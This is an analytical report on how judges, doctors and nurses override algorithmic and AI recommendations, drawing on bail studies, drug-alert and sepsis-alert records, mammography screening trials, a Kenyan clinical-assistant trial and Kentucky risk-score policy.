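The difference is the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge releases minus the rate the algorithm would have if it released the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 84.5% of defendants and 16% of those released commit misconduct, compared with 13.8% under the algorithm, the difference is 2.2 points, because the judge released riskier people than the algorithm would have. Judges who rank defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but are more lenient or stricter, have a difference of zero however often they override it.

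On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, but the plausible range is wide, from about 42% to 97%. The evidence that most judges did worse than chance is therefore much weaker than the evidence that most did worse than the algorithm.

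Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This suggests that the defendants whom judges detained were no riskier, on average, than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. If all 1,000 had been released, about 147 would have.

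Other aims probably don't explain why some judges look inaccurate. The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences. They also tested a more sophisticated machine-learning model, which outperformed an estimated 95% of the judges.

### What the better judges did differently

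The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify exactly which ones beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore put the judges who had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm into a "low-skill" group and everyone else into a "high-skill" group. The low-skill group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's and the high-skill group's was 1.5 points below it. These differences are not all due to luck, because when a judge's earlier cases predicted a rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was on average 0.69 points above it.

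The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and did not differ clearly from them in experience, gender, race or political party. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with so many characteristics to compare and only 62 judges, that difference could be chance.

High-skill and low-skill judges used the information in the risk score in almost the same way, but differed in how they used information that the score left out. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which do predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, substance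 abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

High-skill judges also required money bail less often and imposed conditions such as supervision or drug treatment more often. Supervision might itself prevent misconduct, so some of these judges may have beaten the algorithm by changing what defendants did after release rather than by predicting it better.

Low-skill judges became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Angelova and colleagues attribute this to judges giving too much weight to vivid, recent events. Fear of blame could produce the same pattern, since such a case reminds judges what can happen after a release, and the data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

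These judges had little chance to learn anything beyond what was in a written report. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might learn more useful information, but they would also have more opportunity to be misled by irrelevant details.

### Evidence from hiring, medicine and the laboratory

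Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar problem among hiring managers in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). According to Angelova and colleagues, managers in the study who frequently overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. Among bail judges, by contrast, the frequency of overrides did not indicate skill. The hiring result may partly reflect the managers' circumstances, for instance if those who most needed to fill a post were more willing to ignore the advice.

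Doctors can depart from medical guidelines, as they can from AI recommendations, and research on these departures is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But they also cite a study in which physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't apply to them, or they may overestimate their own judgment.

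The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining people with AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI alone, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own.

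Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 70% of the time, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. They disagree in 34% of cases, and the doctor is right in only about a fifth of those. If the doctor overrides the AI in a random half of the disagreements, the pair is right 80% of the time, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the doctor would need some way of recognising when it is wrong.

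The value of a human-AI team also depends on what a hospital would otherwise use. The team's 80% is ten points higher than the result for a doctor without AI and ten points lower than the result for AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, also cited by Medical Economics, reached a similar conclusion to the meta-analysis, finding that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

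### The medical case for leaving the doctor out

AI now outperforms doctors by a large margin on many medical tests. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported in *Science* that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real cases from an emergency department (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026).

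In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The panel questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that there were 304 cases and that physicians without references were right on 22% of them. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

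The comparison did not include specialists or teams, who would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal. A specialist who reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses might be much closer to it in accuracy than the generalists were. But Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that much of the system's advantage came from the underlying AI models, so the gap may widen as those models improve. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study took place in simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients.

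These figures measure the performance gap between AI alone and doctors alone, but not what would happen if a doctor reviewed the AI's diagnosis. A doctor who could not have found a rare disease unaided might still recognise it once the AI had named it, and accept the diagnosis.

An essay in the medical journal JAMA makes the stronger claim that review itself does harm. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, at five tasks:

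- gathering information from patients
- listing possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment in line with guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some clinical settings by 2030.

Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist.

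The essay gives two reasons doctors might make AI's decisions worse. Doctors may override good advice because of algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts. They may also lose skill as they rely on AI, and so override it badly. Researchers have already observed this loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports a study in which GPT-4 alone achieved a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used it scored 76%. Bad overrides may explain only part of the gap, because a doctor who consults a chatbot can also ask the wrong question or leave out an important symptom, and so never receive the advice the model would have given with the full case.

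The other is a study of 461 real patient visits, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler describe in a reply to a critic. An AI system questioned each patient by online chat and then recommended treatment. Physicians saw the patient, had access to the AI's recommendation and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse. This is closer to ordinary medical oversight than a written test, because the AI gathered its own information from real patients. But busy physicians may not have read the AI's recommendation, and a physician who ignored it was not really reviewing the AI.

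The essay treats older research inconsistently. Emanuel and colleagues set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but the comparison between 92% and 76% also used a model that is now outdated. Newer models would probably score higher, which supports the essay's prediction about AI working alone. The effect of adding a doctor is harder to project from old studies, because a better model might also give clearer explanations or lead doctors to override it less often.

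They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together. Their comparison with chess also suggests that a person can remain useful for some time after AI becomes the better performer. According to Medical Economics, no unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005, but AI alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers only by 2017. For perhaps a decade, then, some people who would have lost to the machine could still improve its play. However, members of those teams were experts at working with chess programs, and few doctors have similar training.

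### What accuracy leaves out

The American Medical Association opposes taking doctors out of these decisions. In the same month as the essay, it published a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). A professional association has an obvious interest in that position, so individual physicians' objections are more useful for weighing the evidence.

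In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. But he argues that Emanuel and colleagues neglect what physicians contribute beyond diagnosis and treatment. The title refers to a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door and loses the other work he did.

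Wachter also questioned whether AI could obtain the right facts from patients. In a University of Oxford study, AI performed much worse when lay people described a case to it than when researchers supplied a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the participants were describing somebody else's illness, and that some reported "the worst headache of my life" as just a bad headache. They argue that real patients would not make that mistake. They may be right about that example, but patients can also leave out symptoms they don't know are important.

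Medical decisions that look better on paper do not always make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. Because the assistant supported clinicians rather than replacing them, the trial provides little evidence about AI working alone. But it shows why a study that measures correct diagnoses or compliance with guidelines may not show whether patients do better without a doctor's review.

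Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in an Annals of Internal Medicine commentary that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, so there may be no single correct answer. This makes overrides harder to score. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Parsons reports no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

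Suppose an AI recommends a drug that lowers the risk of a stroke, but the patient has fallen several times and fears a serious bleed more than a stroke. A doctor who agrees to stop the drug has a good reason to override the AI, but a researcher who scores decisions against a clinical guideline would count the override as an error. If such cases are common, studies that score decisions this way overstate the harm that doctors do by overriding. These cases give only limited support for human review, though, because an AI could also ask patients about their goals, and a doctor might guess those goals wrongly.

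Parsons and Rodman think the doctor's lasting role is accountability, because people who must answer for a decision weigh it differently from a system with nothing to lose. This is true, but accountability can make decisions worse as well as better. If a doctor expects more blame for overriding the AI than for following it, accountability will discourage the overrides they defend. They add that accountability is real only while the doctor still reasons about the decision, so a doctor who signs whatever the system recommends doesn't provide it.

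### Whether a bad average justifies never overriding

The bail results suggest that a judge who knows nothing else about their own skill should follow the algorithm more often, but not that every judge should always do so. The low-skill group added 3.5 points of misconduct and the high-skill group removed 1.5, so the overall average of 2.4 implies that the high-skill group heard roughly 22% of cases. If only those judges could override, misconduct would be about 0.3 points lower than under the algorithm alone. That gain is small compared with the 2.4 points from removing everyone's discretion, and a court could achieve it only if it could identify the high-skill judges. Judges would struggle to tell whether they were in that group, since they never learn how the people they detained would have behaved.

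The average also mixes overrides made for good and bad reasons. Suppose an overseer overrides the system 100 times. Ninety of these overrides are based on a general impression, and 36 of them are right. The other ten are based on clear evidence that the system used the wrong person's record, and nine of them are right. In total, 45 overrides are right and 55 are wrong, so banning overrides would reduce errors by ten. Allowing only the ten based on clear evidence would be better than a ban, because they would correct nine errors and add one. A study that reports only the total would make this overseer's power to override look worthless.

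The better judges differed in the information they used, not only in how often they overrode the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are relevant and giving them regular feedback about the defendants they release. They also suggest adding the useful facts to the algorithm, which would improve its recommendations but leave judges with less to contribute.

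Past accuracy may also not hold when conditions change. The bail study ends in March 2020, when the pandemic halted the in-person interviews that supported the risk assessment and the city temporarily stopped using the algorithm. Its accuracy over the previous three years did not guarantee that it would be accurate once courts and daily life worked differently. A person may notice such a change before there are enough new outcomes to measure it. But people can also imagine changes that have not happened, so the possibility of change is a reason to override on specific evidence, not on a general sense that times are unusual.

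If everyone stopped overriding the algorithm, its errors would also become harder to discover. The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and those releases show how such people behave when free. If the judges had followed every recommendation to detain, Angelova and colleagues would have had no misconduct data on this group and could not have checked the recommendations. Some overrides that looked like mistakes in the individual case were therefore useful as evidence. A court that relied more heavily on the algorithm would need another source of that evidence.

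A comparison of averages can miss rare errors that do enormous harm. Suppose that human review adds ten minor errors per 1,000 decisions but prevents one disaster in every 10,000. Review is then worthwhile if a disaster does more than 100 times as much harm as a minor error. But a study of 1,000 decisions would have about a 90% chance of including no such disaster, in which case review would appear only to add errors. The possibility of disaster does not by itself justify human review, because a reviewer could also miss the disastrous error, or cause a disaster by overriding a correct recommendation.

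Angelova and colleagues partly addressed this problem by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and found that 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. To keep their estimates conservative, however, they used the lowest available cost within each category, so they counted every offence against a person, even murder, at the cost of an assault.

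## Hospital records: alerts, nurses and doctors

Doctors' responses to prescription-checking software seem to contradict the idea that people hesitate to override machines. When a doctor orders a drug, the software applies fixed rules and warns of an allergy, a risky combination or an unsuitable dose. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. At two Saudi hospitals where the software generated 4.4 million alerts, the rate was 95%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

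Many of these overrides were sound. Pharmacists and doctors who compared them with guidelines and patients' charts judged between 29.4% and 100% appropriate, depending on the study. In one study of outpatients, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

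### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

Doctors often know something that the alert rule doesn't account for. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, two of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but 60% when the patient had already taken a painkiller of this type and only about 4% when the patient had not. Patients' earlier tolerance of the drugs probably explains much of this difference.

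Clinicians also receive too many alerts to consider each one carefully. In the Saudi hospitals, every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients set off 323 alerts. At that rate, ordering ten drugs for a patient would set off about 32 alerts, and a doctor who spent 20 seconds on each would need nearly 11 minutes. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians who see enough false alarms can start to dismiss alerts by habit and then miss the true warnings too.

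Alerts are also easy to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital with three levels of prescription alert. Reminders stopped the prescription 1% of the time, warnings 54.2% and mandatory alerts 96.9%. The difference may partly reflect how serious the problems were at each level. The mandatory figure is also weak evidence that doctors agreed, since they presumably had little choice.

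Wrongly overriding a drug alert seldom has serious consequences for the doctor, because most ignored warnings harm nobody. When nearly every colleague dismisses the same warning, dismissing it is also customary practice, which helps the doctor's defense in a malpractice suit. Under the threshold model, doctors who think an alert is probably wrong and risk little by rejecting it can be expected to override often, so drug alerts fit the model better than they first appear to.

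### Sepsis warnings

Clinicians also ignore many warnings from machine-learning tools, which find patterns in past patients' data instead of applying fixed rules. The health-records company Epic sells a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the tool's alerts in 2023.

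False alarms are again a large part of the explanation. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) describes an outside test of Epic's widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so a clinician who knew nothing else about a patient would usually be right to doubt one. Epic says a newer version performs better.

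Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped to design another sepsis system, TREWS, at Johns Hopkins University. In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. This figure does not measure the harm from rejecting alerts, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm and may have confirmed the clearest cases, which could also have been the easiest to treat.

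### Mammograms that only the AI finds suspicious

In the German screening program, radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts that contradicted their own reading. Eisemann and colleagues report that doctors called the woman back after only 541 of the 1,077 accepted alerts, so they acted on about a quarter of all the alerts.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial, which covered 54,991 women, allows a comparison between flags from AI and flags from people. A conference of radiologists discussed every mammogram that a radiologist or the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of women the conference called back.

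| Who flagged the mammogram | Share called back |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% |

The conference gave less weight to the AI than to a second radiologist, although the AI's flags were more informative. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 25% of the women called back after flags from the AI and one radiologist had cancer, compared with 2.5% of those called back after flags from two radiologists.

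The gap cannot be due entirely to the conference calling back only the most worrying of the AI's cases, although that would raise the first percentage. The figures imply about 61 cancers among 632 mammograms that the AI and one radiologist flagged, and about nine among 629 that two radiologists flagged. Diagnostic Imaging also describes a woman whom two radiologists did not call back despite a high AI score. Doctors later found an invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node.

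These doctors seem to have trusted the AI too little, and fear of contradicting it clearly did not stop them from rejecting its warnings. One possible reason is that a radiologist who flags an image can defend that decision in the conference, while software cannot. Group decisions may also spread the blame for a missed cancer, because no doctor rejects the warning alone.

### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

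False alarms cannot explain every high override rate. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check the notes from each visit as the clinician types them. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. A green mark means the model flagged no problems, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but need not follow.

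*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is 23.2% if only complete non-compliance counts as an override, and 80.5% if partial compliance also counts.

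In the Kenyan trial that Ranji described, the experts judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions to be unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they followed it to some extent in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. Many presumably acted on one part of a good recommendation and skipped another. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the harm to patients from ignoring the advice is unclear.

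The trial used no rewards or penalties to encourage compliance. OpenAI funded and helped to analyse an earlier study at the same clinics, in which managers did apply pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. In the first weeks, this was 35–40% in both groups, even though clinicians in the comparison group could not see the warnings.

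Some obstacles were practical. The software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. Others had explained a plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. Accepting the AI's recommendation can therefore be embarrassing, which pushes clinicians towards overriding it.

Penda made the software faster, coached its clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Independent doctors who did not know which visits had used the assistant found 13% fewer treatment errors in the assisted group during this period. In the first month the reduction had been only 4%, which could have been due to chance.

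The pressure to comply probably improved care because most of the advice was good. But the ranking counted every remaining red warning against the clinician, even those rightly rejected. The independent doctors found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where treatment advice stayed red, and none in the rest. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the assistant were leaving no warnings red. Some may have resolved every real problem, while others may have stopped overriding advice even when they were right to. The study did not separately measure how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, so its results cannot distinguish between the two.

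### Nurses who need a doctor's approval

A doctor can often dismiss an alert alone, but a nurse may need permission. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of the story in Becker's Hospital Review, an alert indicated that one of Beebe's patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an exception, and Beebe feared discipline if an override proved wrong.

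Beebe therefore lacked full authority and had a reason not to use the authority she had. Even when the evidence is clear, a nurse in this position must find a doctor and argue the case. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a nurse could dismiss a real case of sepsis and delay urgent treatment. It weakens the nurse's veto more when the doctor responds slowly or doesn't take the objection seriously.

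Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, objected without permission to a treatment prompted by a sepsis alert. The alert had led the charge nurse, who was supervising the shift, to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with low blood pressure. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead prescribed a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it.

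Hart had strong evidence from the bedside, but the override still depended on a doctor being within earshot. The software only raised an alert. A protocol turned the alert into an instruction to give fluids, and a supervisor enforced it. A hospital can therefore describe its AI as advisory even when the nurse experiences its advice as an order.

Some hospitals require nurses to evaluate alerts but leave them free to disagree. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that policy there requires staff to evaluate each alert from a central monitoring team. Mitchell estimates that half are false. Evaluating them takes nurses away from other patients. Kaiser says that its care teams still make the decisions.

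Evidence on how many nurses face these limits is weak. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed about 2,300 nurses. According to American Nurse, 69% of those who work where AI heavily directs care said it routinely contradicts what they know to be right. American Nurse also reports that most cannot override it, but gives no figure. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Individual accounts also overlap. Beebe appears in the Journal's report, Scientific American and National Nurses United's magazine, and has served as a representative of an affiliated union.

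Concern about discipline has continued since 2023. In early 2025, IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reported that the union had helped to organise more than 20 demonstrations. The union's demands included protection for nurses who disregard automated advice. This shows that nurses' representatives see punishment as a real risk, but it does not show how often hospitals punish nurses for disregarding the advice.

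### Rules about recording reasons

Documentation rules can make rejecting an AI's advice more burdensome than accepting it. The Federation of State Medical Boards advises the state boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Under its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a doctor who follows an AI's treatment advice should "be prepared to provide a rationale", but a doctor who departs from it should "document the rationale behind the deviation" and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly.

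The difference is smaller than those two instructions suggest. The guidance also requires doctors to document how they used any AI output, whether or not they agreed with it. It warns that following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who accepts advice therefore needs a reason too, but the guidance does not explicitly require the doctor to write it down.

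The guidance also makes it hard to justify disagreeing with the AI. Doctors should generally reject its advice only because following it would not meet the standard of care. Suppose the AI recommends one of two equally acceptable drugs, and the doctor prefers the other because the patient will find it easier to take. The doctor has a sensible reason for the override, but not the kind the guidance calls for, because following the AI would also have met the standard.

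The FSMB's guidance is advice to boards and doctors, but boards can also punish excessive deference to AI. According to the New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), which cites the FSMB, failing to understand or oversee AI properly could amount to unprofessional conduct, with penalties ranging from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence. That threat makes it riskier for doctors to accept a wrong recommendation, which partly offsets the extra burden on overrides. The rules may change again, because in May 2026 the FSMB (2026) set up a working group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor.

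Hospital practice varies, and requiring staff to give reasons for overrides may have little effect. In the Saudi hospitals, staff recorded no reason for 37.7% of overrides. Choosing "will monitor" from a menu takes a second and is unlikely to deter anyone, but it gives a later reviewer very little information. Writing an explanation takes longer and would deter some overrides, though the explanation could protect the doctor in a lawsuit.

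### What a log entry can show

Logs count some dismissed alerts as overrides even though the clinician did not reject the recommendation and sometimes agreed with it. One common reason doctors dismiss a drug alert is that they will adjust the dose as recommended. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), clinicians said they dismissed alerts when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, when the patient was not in their care, or when an urgent task could not wait.

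Other dismissals involve hardly any decision at all. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* examined 66,049 alerts in Singapore that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The alert appeared every time a doctor opened the patient's record, so ten dismissals could come from a doctor who considered the question once and then reopened the record nine times, or from one who never read the alert. Korom and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting dismissals in Kenya, where a visit left in red could mean that the clinician had not seen the warning, had not read it or had deliberately rejected it.

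Agreement is just as ambiguous, because the clinician might have made the same decision without the AI. Researchers can test this by running the software silently for a comparison group. In the Kenyan study, clinicians in the comparison group never saw the model's advice, yet about 60% of their visits ended without a red warning. The figure was 80% for clinicians who had the assistant and were under pressure to use it. The system accounted for only about 20 percentage points of that 80%, so a count of compliant visits would overstate its effect.

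The German screening study allows a similar comparison, because the software also rated mammograms that radiologists read without it. When at least one radiologist used the software, 5.2% of the examinations it tagged as normal still went to a conference. When neither radiologist used it, and so neither saw the tags, the figure was 5.1%. Seeing the tag apparently made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with it.

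Among the examinations tagged as normal, doctors diagnosed cancer less often in the group that used the software. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000, compared with 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000, in the other group. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference could be chance, and the two groups of women may have differed because radiologists chose when to use the software. But the tag may also have led some radiologists to look less carefully, so that they sent just as many women to the conference but missed more of those who had cancer.

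## Court records: bail and sentencing

American judges can disregard a risk score without anyone's permission, whereas a nurse may need a doctor's permission to ignore a sepsis alert. The law leaves bail and sentencing decisions to the judge, and the score is only advice. Court records can therefore show whether blame still influences people whose authority to override is secure.

### How a risk score reaches a judge

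A risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to commit another offence or, before trial, to miss a court date. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that almost all the tools in American courts are weighted checklists. Each answer about the defendant adds a fixed number of points to the score, and the designers set those numbers by analysing past cases. Simple checklists can be as accurate as more elaborate software. In research the paper cites, tools that used only two facts about a defendant were as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product with access to 136.

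The form that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 had 12 yes-or-no questions, which McKay reproduces. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a previously missed court date (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and no verified local address (2) would score 13, the highest score in the "moderate" range. A defendant who also had no verified means of support would score 14, which counted as "high". Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, described the case to a judge by phone. The judge might hear the risk level but not the points, and decided in a few minutes.

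Defendants have challenged risk scores in court with little success. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected that the sentencing judge had considered a score from COMPAS, software whose maker kept its workings secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must explain which other factors support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn the judge of the score's limits, for instance that it is based on data about groups and not on the individual.

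The *Loomis* conditions apply to judges who use a score, whereas the American medical boards' guidance most clearly requires doctors to record their reasons when they reject an AI's advice. But a judge can usually satisfy *Loomis* by citing the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the offence, so the conditions may do little to discourage judges from deferring to the score.

### Kentucky's recommendation of leniency

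A 2011 Kentucky law added lenient recommendations to existing risk scores. Albright's study of the law covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. It excludes some minor offences because the law also required police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests.

One analysis compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, judges required no money bail for about 31% of the first group. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, while decisions about high-risk defendants changed little.

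The other comparison was between defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants just below the line. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for these defendants and because those just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is an estimate of the recommendation's effect. Judges were lenient in only 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this was an increase of about 40%.

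That estimate is too high if some judges had not heard the risk levels before the law made them compulsory. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The jump in leniency at that line was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been hearing the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases gives an increase of 30–40%. The pre-law figures are noisy because they cover less than three months.

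New information does not explain this change well. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero, meaning no convictions, no missed court dates and no other risk factors. Judges had little need for software to see that these people were low-risk, yet the share who received lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Reduced liability explains the increase better than the effort of overriding, which is unlikely to explain much of it because a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough to override. However, people often stick with a default even when leaving it is easy, and the experiment cannot rule out that some judges did so.

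### How the effect faded

Most judges continued to override the recommendation often. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation about 63% of the time. Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of these defendants and others to almost none. The recommendation gave every judge the same protection from blame, so much of this variation must come from something else, such as the judges' own views or what local voters would tolerate.

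The law also had little effect on how many people left jail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law.

This is consistent with Albright's result, because many defendants who have to post money do so. When a judge drops the requirement for someone who would have paid, the decision is more lenient, but the defendant goes home either way. The decision matters much more for people who cannot pay. McKay describes Keith White, who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail in 2018 because he could not post $7,500.

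Lenient decisions also became less common again. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose 13 points in the months after the law, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the publication. Albright's data end in June 2013, before most of this decline.

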